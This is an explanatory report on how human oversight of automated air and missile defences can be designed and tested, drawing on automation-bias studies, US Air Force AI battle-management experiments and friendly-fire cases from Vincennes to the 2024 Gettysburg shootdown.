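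## Designing human oversight and testing whether it works

Searching a simulation for failures tests the software, but most raid defences also have a crew who can approve, stop or limit what the software does, and simulated raids can leave that crew out. *Establishing Human Performance (Decision Making) and Natural Environment Consistency* (Blake and Hummel, 2004) describes an early version of the US Navy's raid testbed that ran almost every defensive system in fully automated mode, with no model of the people at the consoles. The exception was an electronic-warfare system that had no such mode, so the Navy planned to add a simulated operator. A probability of raid annihilation from such a testbed applies to a ship whose crew hardly ever intervenes. Testers need separate evidence to learn whether a real crew would improve or worsen that result.

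### Four ways to divide the decision

| Arrangement | What the person decides | When | What the person needs to know | If the person does nothing during the raid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each engagement | Whether to engage one track | Just before launch | The identity evidence for that track | No launch |
| Approval of a group | Whether to engage every track on a list | Just before the first launch | What the tracks have in common, and which one fits worst | No launches |
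| Supervision with a veto | Whether to stop an engagement | Before launch, or in flight if the weapon allows it | Which engagement looks wrong | The system fires |
| Limits set beforehand | Where, when and at what types of target the system may fire | Minutes to days earlier | Expected threats and civil traffic | The system fires within the limits |

Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that the Patriot air defence system fires in semi-automatic mode only after an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it from doing so. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

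Approving tracks as a group saves time, but small doubts about each track add up. If each of ten tracks has a 98% chance of being hostile and the errors are independent, there is an 18% chance that at least one is not hostile. An officer who would accept a 2% risk for each track might not accept 18% for the list, so the display should show the risk for each track and for the whole list, with the least certain track at the top.

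An officer who sets limits beforehand can spend an hour with maps and flight schedules, far longer than anyone can spend on a track during a raid. But the officer has to judge types of object without seeing the particular object the system may engage. A rule that allows the system to engage anything low, fast and inbound also allows it to engage a friendly jet returning low and fast with a broken transponder. A defence can combine limits with one of the other arrangements, such as a veto over engagements the limits allow.

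### Twelve threats in 60 seconds

In a hypothetical raid, 12 threats appear at once and each needs a decision within 60 seconds. If a careful review takes 10 seconds, one operator can review only six of them in time.

| Change | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Second operator | 12 reviews, with no time to spare | Another trained person on every watch, and a risk that both commit the same interceptor |
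| Third operator | 12 reviews in about 40 seconds | More staff and more coordination |
| Group approval (three groups of four, 15 seconds each) | 12 decisions in 45 seconds | Less than four seconds' thought per track |
| Another 60 seconds of warning | 12 reviews by one operator | More distant sensors, and decisions based on poorer tracks |
| Priority rules | Still six reviews, but of the tracks that most need a person | The ranking may be wrong, and the other six need a default |

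A second operator helps less than the table suggests, because some reviews take longer than others. If review times vary independently with a standard deviation of four seconds, each of the two operators will overrun about half the time, so both will finish within 60 seconds in only about a quarter of raids. Three operators with four tracks each will all finish in time in about 98% of raids, though this figure excludes the time they need to divide the tracks and agree on shared interceptors.

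Adding warning time can be the most expensive change. To gain 60 seconds against the supersonic sea-skimming missile in the earlier example, a ship would have to detect it at 40 nautical miles instead of 10. That is far beyond the horizon of the ship's own radar, so the ship would need an aircraft or another distant sensor. It would also need a data link, which can deliver late or duplicate tracks.

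Priority rules don't give the operator more time, and their value depends on what happens to the tracks nobody reviews. Suppose one of the 12 tracks is an airliner that the software has wrongly selected for engagement. The operator reviews six tracks chosen at random, notices the mistake 90% of the time if the airliner is among them, and never blocks a real threat.

| | Approval of each engagement | Supervision with a veto |
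|---|---|---|
| Real threats engaged, out of 11 | 5.5 on average | 11 |
| Chance that the system engages the airliner | 5% | 55% |

The operator works equally fast and equally well in both columns. If a priority rule always put the airliner among the first six tracks, its risk would be 10% under either arrangement, and the veto would look much better because the system would still engage all 11 threats. If the rule put the airliner among the last six, its risk would be zero under approval and 100% under a veto. This could easily happen if the software puts the tracks with the most uncertain classifications first. The airliner rated "96% hostile" because of an old flight-plan file would look like a clear case and go to the bottom of the list. Some of the operator's reviews should therefore go to randomly chosen "clear" tracks, or to tracks whose classification conflicts with a separate source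 of identity.

### How supervision fails

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automation more than its accuracy justifies. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. An operator makes an error of commission by approving the engagement of an airliner because it is labelled "hostile", and an error of omission by ignoring a missile because the software never flagged it.

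More accurate software can make the bias worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has seen 5,000 correct recommendations has little reason to spend ten seconds checking the next one.

Supervisors can also have too much to do, or too little. After Patriot shot down two allied aircraft in 2003, the general in charge of the Army's air defence school described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led the resulting work on operator vigilance. He thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to stay alert for hours while nothing unusual happens.

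Operators who have been watching passively also need time to understand the situation before they can intervene. If that takes 15 seconds in the 12-threat raid, one operator can review four tracks instead of six. If the software alerts the operator only when 30 seconds remain, there is time to review only one track.

Supervisors' skills also fade because they get little practice at the work the software does for them. Hawley argues that highly automated systems often need more expert crews, since operators have to understand how the software reaches a decision to know when it is wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army instead reduced both the experience and the training of Patriot crews. Much of the remaining training was rote drills, which left crews poorly prepared for unusual cases. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, the laboratory concluded that the main human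 shortfall was a loss of "effective control". Operators have effective control when they, not the software, make the final decision to engage.

Hawley's account draws on more than 35 years with one system and is not a controlled experiment, so it can't show how much each problem contributed. In its favour, he had set out most of these problems in a 1992 working paper, and a senior technical specialist on the later Army investigation told him that the paper had predicted what happened in 2003.

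### What the experiments measured

Kahn and colleagues report a controlled experiment on a closely related task. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point had seven or ten seconds to classify each pictured aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice that was randomly right or wrong, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries, similar in age and education, who had taken the same test in 2022.

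In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of trials and the public did so in 9.0%. These percentages also count trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18%, according to the paper's statistical model. The cadets may have done better because of their training, but the study can't establish that because they also volunteered, knew more about AI than the public and took the test three years later.

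The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials, and the public in 45.1%. The cadets' figure covers 516 trials, which is about the number of all their easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice matched their first answer. It therefore appears to include many people who kept an answer because the AI agreed with it, so it doesn't show how often people reject good advice or whether distrust is a bigger problem than over-reliance.

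Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often (8.5% against 4.6%) when they were told that the adviser had been extensively tested. Crews who hear that a system is "tested" may trust it more, so they also need to know which conditions the tests covered.

Evidence on automation bias from other fields is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, while studies of experts doing familiar work found weaker effects or none. This is only partly reassuring, because Patriot crews were trained, had a great deal at stake and, by Hawley's account, still trusted the system too much. Testers also cannot assume they know how time pressure affects reliance on automation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology paper,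 cites one study in which time pressure increased reliance and another in which it reduced it.

The US Air Force's experiments are closer to military command but concern slower decisions. Its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) brings software developers and battle managers together for two weeks to build and test AI tools. In DASH 2, held in summer 2025, seven teams built tools to match weapons to targets. The final demonstrations compared the speed, number and quality of the options that crews produced with and without the tools.

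The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force, who said the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while operators took 16 minutes to produce three. Some of the software's options were not viable, such as using an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that accuracy was on a par with human performance, and that one adjustment to an algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%.

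So many options make human oversight harder. Two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. At ten seconds each, a person would need 50 minutes to review the solutions to one problem, three times as long as the crews took to plan by hand. In practice, the software would have to discard most solutions before anyone saw them, and testers would need to check what it discards.

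DASH 3, later in 2025, tested plans that combine several actions, such as a bomber's route and its refuelling. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the tools took under a minute, and 97% of the best tools' plans were viable. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable. These figures compare the best software with typical human performance, so they probably overstate the average benefit. The simulation didn't fully include weather, and staff announced effects such as a closed airfield manually. DASH 3 is therefore a weak test of the weather fault seen in DASH 2.

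A follow-up in May 2026 linked three tools that identified objects, matched capabilities to them and generated plans. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes a captain whose team completed five or six tasks in the time it had previously needed for one. Linking tools also combines their errors. If each tool is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that researchers collected workload data in a later DASH experiment, but gives no figures.

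| Evidence | Task | Live engagement decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | Identifying pictured aircraft in seconds | No: an online survey with no weapon |
| DASH 2 | Matching weapons to targets | No: planning in a battle lab |
| DASH 3 and the May 2026 follow-up | Building plans of action | No: planning in simulation |
| Hawley on Patriot | Supervising a real air defence | Yes, in combat, but without experimental control |

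Showing that an operator can catch a wrongful engagement in ten seconds requires an experiment with real crews, real displays and the time limits of a raid. Saving 15 minutes of planning is valuable, but it doesn't show that.

### A test of the crew and the software together

Testers can run the same simulated raids with the software alone, with the crew alone, and with both. Without the software-only runs, nobody can tell whether the crew improves on the software or merely slows it down. The tests should use ordinary crews and simulated or disabled weapons.

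Testers insert wrong recommendations and friendly tracks into some of these raids. An airliner might carry a "hostile" label from an old flight-plan file, or a friendly jet might swap tracks with a missile. Crews should know that a session may contain faults, but not when or what kind. Some errors should be of kinds the crew has never rehearsed. Hawley found that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of Patriot software upgrades, especially when events did not go as planned.

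The hardest choice is how often to insert an error. If one recommendation in 20 is wrong, testers collect data quickly, but the crew soon becomes more suspicious than it would be on a real watch, where errors are rare. With two errors per crew over several long sessions, 30 crews would provide only 60 observations. If they caught 54, the detection rate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 80% to 95%. It is worth paying for more crews because rare errors give a more realistic estimate. Testers can use frequent errors for early comparisons between displays.

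Tests should vary load and fatigue separately. A basic design might use three, six and 12 tracks, each in the first and last hour of a watch, and repeat all six combinations under every oversight arrangement the defence offers. Testers should randomise the order so that they don't mistake the effect of practice for an effect of the arrangement. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, describes an experiment on planning missile strikes in which the time limits tightened towards the end of a mission. This lets testers compare the same person's behaviour before and after the pressure rises, but fatigue rises over the same period, so they should tighten the limits early in some missions.

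Four measures cover most of what matters. In this notional test, 1,000 recommendations include 20 wrong ones:

| Measure | What testers count | Notional result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of errors | Wrong recommendations the crew notices, even if too late | 18 of 20 |
| Time to stop | Time from the wrong recommendation until the weapon can no longer fire | Median 9 seconds, slowest 21 |
| Correct overrides | Wrong recommendations the crew stops in time | 15 of 20 |
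| Harmful overrides | Correct recommendations the crew blocks or delays too long | 49 of 980 |

The crew stopped three quarters of the wrong recommendations and blocked only 5% of the correct ones, but 49 of its 64 overrides were wrong, and the total number of errors rose from 20 to 54. That might still be a good trade if the 15 correct overrides saved airliners and a later shot could stop most of the 49 threats, but it would be a very bad one if the 15 only kept interceptors from being wasted on false tracks. Testers should report the consequences of each kind of override separately, because a single accuracy score would hide this difference.

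### Following the stop command to the weapon

A stop command has not succeeded until the weapon can no longer do harm. In a hypothetical engagement, an operator takes five seconds to notice an error, three to decide and one to press the control. The message takes half a second to reach the launcher, which takes another half-second to act. If the system fires eight seconds after announcing the engagement, the stop takes effect two seconds after launch, even though all the equipment met its specification.

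Testers should therefore measure the result at the weapon. They can put a dummy missile in the launcher and record whether the electrical firing signal reaches it. For a gun, they need to record when the last round is fired, and for a laser, when the beam shuts off. If operators can abort an interceptor in flight, a few live trials should confirm that it responds and show where the debris falls.

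The command also has to work when the system is under strain. Testers can send it while the network is busy, the display has frozen, a link has just returned or two operators have given opposite orders. They should check that stopping one engagement doesn't affect the other 11, and that the assignment software doesn't immediately order another shot at the same aircraft under a new track number. By the rule of three, showing a failure rate below 1% again takes about 300 stops without a failure. Testers can practically run that many with dummy weapons, but they should spread the trials across these conditions.

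The FAA's rules require automated systems to be designed with a manual override, a warning when the automation fails or degrades, and a warning when a user manually selects a potentially unsafe mode. Testers can check that each warning appears. A warning that nobody notices meets the design rule without giving the crew any control, so testers can also ask the crew afterwards what mode the system was in.

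### Should a person have to approve?

The main argument for more automation is the number of missiles and the short time available to respond. Someone who attended the Golden Dome industry day told Defense One that the programme might face dozens or hundreds of missiles instead of a handful, with very little time to hit them. Hawley criticises Patriot but accepts that defending against large numbers of ballistic missiles requires a high level of automation. He also warns that operators who trust the software too little can supervise it so closely that it fails to do its job.

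However, the software doesn't identify targets any better when time is short. In Hawley's explanation of Patriot's troubles, the Army adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s defence designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower airspace, where friendly and civilian aircraft also fly and ambiguous tracks are much more common. The case for automation is therefore strongest where almost nothing harmless resembles the target, which isn't true of a raid over a busy coast, however urgent.

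Slow authorisation is partly an organisational problem. In CSIS's *Golden Dome One Year In* (2026), retired Lieutenant General Daniel Karbler argues for pushing authority to engage down to "the lowest level possible". Letting a local crew decide could save the time spent consulting a distant headquarters, without handing the decision to software. The crew would still need to know about friendly aircraft nearby.

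Supporters of required human approval say that people can use information the software lacks. For example, an operator may have heard on the radio that a damaged jet is coming home without a transponder. Claude, speaking about DASH 2, expected a person to remain in the loop for the foreseeable future to check whether the software's options were viable. Approval also makes an identifiable person answerable for each engagement, which bears on legal and policy duties.

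But human approval can exist in name only. An operator with 2.5 seconds per threat, as in the opening example, can't weigh the evidence. Hawley describes an automated system with a poorly trained crew as "a de facto fully automated system". Requiring a button press in such cases adds delay and makes someone responsible for a decision they had no real chance to make.

Much of this disagreement is over how many wrongful engagements a crew prevents at a given load and how many real threats its approval step lets through, both of which testers can measure. A crew may prevent most mistakes at three tracks while letting few real threats through, but catch almost no mistakes at 12. The officer who set the limits an hour earlier will then have had more control than the person at the console. In that case, it makes sense to narrow the limits, add people or improve identification, because an unchanged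 approval step would mainly preserve the appearance of control.

JAPCC's *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, from a NATO-accredited air power centre, treats a human in the loop as mandatory during testing, training and early use, followed by a cautious move to supervision. This sequence gathers evidence before the system gains more freedom. But operators who spend months approving mostly correct recommendations may grow complacent, so a long record of approvals doesn't prove that anyone was checking. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system enters service, and calls for certification before the government awards a contract. Some things, such as training and staffing, can still change later, but adding a missing pause between announcement and launch is much harder, so real crews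 should test early prototypes.

### Automation that operators can select

Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* (2026) quotes an August 2026 plan by Guetlein, the Golden Dome director, to let operators select the amount of automation "from none to fully automated". He expects them to move towards full automation as a fight becomes too fast for people to follow.

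This would avoid a fault that Hawley found in Patriot, whose automatic mode was mostly all or nothing and gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. A crew could approve each engagement on a quiet day near an airport, then switch to vetoing engagements during a missile attack. But each setting combines the same equipment with a different human task, so results from one don't carry over to another. In the 12-track example, changing from approval to a veto doubled the number of threats engaged and raised the airliner's risk from 5% to 55%, with no change to the software. Likewise, simulated raids in fully automated mode provide no evidence about how the system performs when it must wait for approval.

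Switching between settings needs its own tests because it affects engagements already in progress. Suppose an operator has approved five engagements, is holding one because the track might be an airliner, and has not reached the other six. The raid is getting worse, so the operator selects full automation. The software could release all seven waiting engagements at once, including the one the operator had held. A safer design would keep individual holds in force through any change of setting, and testers should confirm that the system does this.

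An operator who switches back to manual control halfway through a raid needs time to understand the situation, and must know whether pending launches will stop, wait or continue. Crews can also forget which mode their system is in. In one of the 2003 friendly-fire cases, an order to make launchers ready led to an unintended launch because the units were in automatic mode. Testers should therefore make some switches at the busiest moment, some with a data link down, and some while neighbouring units remain on another setting. They should also let crews choose when to switch, because crews may select a setting too late for it to help.

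With four settings, there are 12 ways to switch from one to another. If testers wanted 29 raids without a failure for each setting and each switch, as in the earlier 90% requirement, they would need 116 raids for the settings and 348 for the switches. Simulators with real crews could provide some of these raids, and the design could forbid the least useful switches. Even so, a smooth dial with dozens of positions would be almost impossible to validate. Two or three clearly different settings would give operators less choice than Guetlein's description suggests, but testers could find out how crews perform in each.

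## What combat and friendly-fire cases reveal about earlier testing

In combat, ordinary crews use fielded software around friendly aircraft at full scale, which safety rules prevent in live trials. After a mistake, investigators sometimes publish enough to show which earlier test could have exposed the fault. Identifying that test requires separating what happened from what the system displayed and what people decided, and early accounts often confuse the three.

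### USS *Gettysburg*, December 2024

The cruiser *Gettysburg* was in charge of air defence for the carrier *Harry S. Truman*'s strike group in the Red Sea. On the night of 21–22 December 2024, hours after the group's first strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen, the cruiser fired two missiles at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier. The first jet's two crew members ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target and fell into the sea. Air Force Times, drawing on the investigation the Navy released in December 2025, reports that the cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

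The cruiser had the jets tagged as "unknown" instead of "friendly". According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the crew mistook the first one for an anti-ship cruise missile like those the Houthis had fired at the group. Two systems for identifying aircraft had been unreliable for weeks. The IFF equipment sometimes showed stale replies, failed to display replies in the encrypted Mode 5, or did not match them to the tracks that ships share. Link 16, the data network friendly aircraft use to report their positions, had failed for about three hours that evening. It came back more than two hours before the cruiser fired, but the investigators still listed a problem with those position reports among the ship's deficiencies.

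The radar picture was poor too. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before firing. The early-warning aircraft overhead also had radar problems.

The sailors on duty at the consoles did not know the IFF system was faulty, and observers on the cruiser believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed. The Houthis had responded sooner than expected, so the group had reassigned some strike jets to defend against drones and missiles. The reassignment surprised the cruiser's captain, who called superiors to voice concern.

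The people who noticed the mistake could not stop it once the missiles were in the air. The strike group's lawyer was the first on its staff to see friendly tracks where the display had shown a missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer running the group's watch did not give an order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The two launches were about a minute apart, so only an order given within seconds could have protected the second jet.

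The crew's ignorance of the IFF fault matters because the fault makes a missing reply weaker evidence that an object is hostile. In the earlier notional example, a missing reply and a fast, direct approach raised the odds that an object was hostile from 1:20 to about 5:1, or 83%. If the ship's own equipment loses half of all replies, a friendly aircraft will appear not to reply 52.5% of the time instead of 5%, and the same evidence will give odds of only about 1:2, or 32%. An operator who believes the equipment is working will still think the object is probably hostile.

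### Which tests could have exposed the fault

Investigators found that the cruiser *Gettysburg* had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. A strike group official complained that they had gone through a list of joint exercises with no chance to try something different when one didn't work. The air-defence plan for that night had not reached every unit. *Gettysburg* commanded the air defence but took no part in planning the strikes.

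The time ships and their aircraft spend operating together matters for finding intermittent faults as well as for practice. Suppose a fault appears on one day in ten, and only when they operate together. Seven days give a 52% chance of seeing it at least once, and 45 days give a 99% chance. Flying many more aircraft past the ship on a single day would not make up for the missing days if the fault comes and goes from day to day.

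A useful interoperability test would have had friendly jets return to the carrier repeatedly with the shared radar network running, while testers counted every jet that lost its "friendly" label. But crews had already seen the IFF faults before the shootdown, so finding them was only part of the problem. Testers could also have switched off the IFF display without warning during a simulated raid, then asked the captain two minutes later which equipment was working. This would have checked whether the captain knew about the failure, which technical tests of the IFF system don't measure.

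A third test would have measured the time from a friendly pilot's call for a ceasefire until no launcher could fire. Measuring only from when an officer presses the stop control would leave out the five minutes in which nobody gave the order.

The IFF problem extended beyond the cruiser. A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had found it "across the board", and that over 30 warships in the same operations had revealed a number of faults in the Aegis software. Testing other cruisers against each other might therefore have missed the IFF fault, because ships with the same software can produce the same wrong picture. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies and started 15 training initiatives. In December 2025, officials said the software repairs were still under way.

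The investigators held the captain responsible despite the equipment's faults. They judged the decision to shoot "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" and "neither responsible nor prudent", but added that people at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy relieved the captain in January 2025. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, also admitted failing to assess how much risk had built up from poor equipment and limited practice. His admission matters for testing because each fault might have seemed tolerable to whoever checked it separately.

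U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three contributing factors in its summary of the case: too little joint training, too little forceful backup on the cruiser, and a lack of cohesion across the group. It does not mention IFF, Link 16 or the software. A validator who relied on that summary would test the crew but not the equipment.

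### Patriot in 2003

US Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. The British Ministry of Defence's accident summary (2004) covers the first, a Royal Air Force Tornado. Hawley's history of Patriot describes the accidental launch that brought down the second.

| | Tornado, 23 March | US Navy F/A-18, 2 April |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | A missile killed both crew members on their way back to base in Kuwait | A missile killed the pilot over Iraq |
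| What the system displayed | An anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radars) heading for the battery, with no IFF reply | A ballistic missile that did not exist |
| What people decided | To fire in self-defence, with about a minute to choose | To make the launchers ready, without realising that automatic mode would then fire |
| Test that could have exposed it | Friendly aircraft flying return routes with their transponders off | Several batteries working close together, with changes of mode during a busy period |

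The British inquiry found that Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. This made the criteria broad enough to include a descending jet. Testers could have discovered the problem by running recorded flights of returning aircraft through the classification software. A test that used only missiles as targets would have made the criteria look good, because they would have recognised every missile.

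The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, reviewed both losses in *Patriot System Performance* (2005). It found that the encrypted IFF mode had worked poorly and that earlier training exercises had shown the same weakness. The board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. As with *Gettysburg*, people had seen the fault before it contributed to a shootdown, so more IFF tests alone would not have addressed the failure to fix known faults.

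The board also criticised how crews used the system. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but Iraq fired few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Automation bias made operators less likely to question the system when it misidentified an aircraft. The most relevant test would have been hours of friendly traffic with an occasional missile. Such a test is dull and expensive to run, but a raid trial packed with targets can't replace it.

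### USS *Vincennes* in 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew believed the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them. The captain fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

The official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, used data tapes from the ship's Aegis system to show that the airliner was climbing throughout and sending a civil transponder code. One operator had reported a military code. The inquiry attributed this to the operator's IFF cursor staying over the departure airport, where it could pick up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. Several crew members remembered seeing the airliner's altitude fall, which the tapes rule out.

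The inquiry concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably distorted how the crew read the data. The case shows the difference between verification and validation. The radar measured altitude correctly, but the large display in front of the captain didn't show it, so the captain relied on what operators called out. The inquiry recommended changing the display.

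The airliner's track number also changed during the encounter, when the system merged two ships' tracks of it. Later analysts have suggested that the old number was then assigned to another aircraft, which was descending, and that someone who asked about the old number received that aircraft's altitude. This is plausible but hard to prove. Testers can check for the problem by changing a track number during an engagement and asking the crew whether the object is climbing or descending.

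A suitable crew test would have put an airliner on a normal route during a simulated gunboat attack, then compared the crew's spoken reports with the recorded data. It would have needed only ordinary simulation equipment and no missiles. Interviewing the crew afterwards would not have been enough, because in the actual incident honest witnesses remembered a descent that never happened.

The 1988 *Vincennes* inquiry looked mainly at what the captain had heard from the crew, and found no culpable conduct. The *Gettysburg* investigators considered everything the captain could have known. Their standard is more useful to testers because it covers information that was on the ship but never reached the person who needed it.

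### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026

The loss of three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait on 2 March 2026 shows how easily people can blame the wrong system for a shootdown. That day, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" and said the cause was under investigation. Newdick (2026), in *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*, recalls initial rumours that a ground-based system such as Patriot had fired.

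By 3 March, people familiar with the case had told Air & Space Forces Magazine that surface-to-air fire was no longer the leading theory. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report in which an unnamed US official said one F/A-18 pilot had launched three missiles. A second official said this happened soon after several Iranian drones had entered Kuwaiti airspace. An unauthenticated video shows an F/A-18 close to a burning F-15E, which is also consistent with a short-range attack by another aircraft.

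Accounts of the friendly-fire shootdown in Kuwait differ on its cause. New Lines linked the shootdown to AI in its headline, *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*, although neither government had yet explained what happened. Laird, in *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense*, attributes it to Kuwaiti air defence operators who misread a cluttered radar picture.

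No later official account appears to have settled the cause. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, wrote in late September that public information had not fully explained the misidentification. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the jets only as "destroyed by friendly fire". CENTCOM's original phrase could cover a fighter as well as a missile battery, so it doesn't contradict the reports about the pilot. Those reports offer the best-supported explanation, but they rely on unnamed officials and unconfirmed video.

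The case's relevance to testing depends on what caused the error. If the pilot made the mistake alone after seeing the aircraft, the case provides almost no evidence about automated defence. A former F/A-18 pilot who spoke to Newdick raised the possibility, while finding it hard to believe, that a ground controller had directed the pilot to the wrong target. In that case, the error could have started with a bad track or label on the ground. It is also unclear whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on. The IFF logs, the history of each track's label and the controller's radio recordings could show which explanation is right. Until someone with access to them publishes a finding, there is no sound basis for citing the case for or against any particular software.

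Attribution can also be quick. On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, and two days later CENTCOM attributed the loss to another US aircraft, a finding that CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) describes as preliminary. Iranian officials had already said the same thing, so an enemy's account can't be dismissed just because of its source. The full investigation still has to explain why the other US aircraft fired.

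### What combat adds to the evidence

Real attacks provide evidence that a test range can't, because the threats are the enemy's actual weapons instead of targets built to resemble them, and the crews have been on watch for weeks. DOT&E reports that the Missile Defense Agency's analysis of such attacks has improved operating methods as well as software. DOT&E also counts sustained regional operations during the 2025 war between Iran and Israel among the year's four significant new capabilities. Radars helping to defend Israel were able to keep tracking threats during raids.

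Combat can also reveal faults that build up slowly. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) describes a timing error that grew the longer a Patriot battery ran without a restart. After about 100 hours, the error had shifted the area where the radar looked for an incoming missile by 687 metres. In February 1991, a battery that had been running for about that long failed to engage a missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Israeli data had revealed the problem two weeks earlier, and corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. A test that ran continuously for several days could have found the fault in peacetime, but the developers had not expected anyone to run a battery for so long.

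Engineers can replay recorded sensor data through new software to see whether it would have handled an event better. Replay works best for testing tracking and identification, because the recorded radar returns don't depend much on later decisions. It works less well for testing the whole engagement. If the new software fires ten seconds earlier, the recording can't show where the debris would have fallen or where the radar would have looked next. Engineers have to simulate those parts, which again raises the question of whether the simulation's models are accurate.

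Recordings can also help check a simulation if analysts freeze its prediction before they look at the recorded result, as they should with live firings.

### How combat records mislead

Investigators usually study the cases that ended badly. Suppose a defence wrongly labels 100 friendly aircraft "hostile", and crews catch the mistake 98 times. The public record might contain the two shootdowns but none of the 98 near misses, which hold most of the information about how the labels go wrong. The third jet that *Gettysburg* targeted became known only because of the shots at the other two. Defence units should therefore record every wrong label that someone corrects, even if nobody fires.

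An attacker that expects a strong defence may send its missiles elsewhere, so the best-defended sites can have the fewest attacks to learn from. A good result against one enemy's older missiles also may not apply to another enemy's newer ones.

A defence's success rate should be calculated from all incoming threats, including those it failed to detect. On 1 March 2026, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. Radar did not detect the drone and no alarm sounded, according to Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026), which relays an Associated Press account of the Army's report. A success rate based only on the tracks the defence engaged would leave out that drone. In a hypothetical attack by 40 drones, a system that detected 30 and stopped 27 could be reported as 90% successful, although it stopped only 68% of the drones.

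Friendly-fire rates also depend on the denominator. In 2003 Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 coalition sorties, or one in 20,500. The Defense Science Board counted nine enemy missiles that Patriot engaged, so the friendly aircraft made up two of the 11 missiles and aircraft combined, or 18%. Both figures are correct, but neither gives the risk to a pilot flying past a Patriot battery, because many of the sorties never went near one. To estimate that risk, analysts would need to count the friendly flights within range of each battery, record which mode the battery was in, and allow for the base rate of real threats.

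The public figures on the Red Sea have a similar gap. Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times before the *Gettysburg* shootdown, which indicates how busy the crews were. The number of friendly aircraft that flew safely past armed ships would be more useful for estimating the rate of wrongful engagements.

It can be difficult to tell whether an interceptor worked. During the 1991 Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush said that Patriot had stopped 41 of the 42 Scud missiles it engaged. The Army later claimed success rates of over 70% in Saudi Arabia and over 40% in Israel. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found the strongest evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of engagements. The other 91% were not necessarily failures. The Scuds often broke up as they fell, and observers had trouble distinguishing a destroyed warhead from a damaged missile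 body or a nearby explosion.

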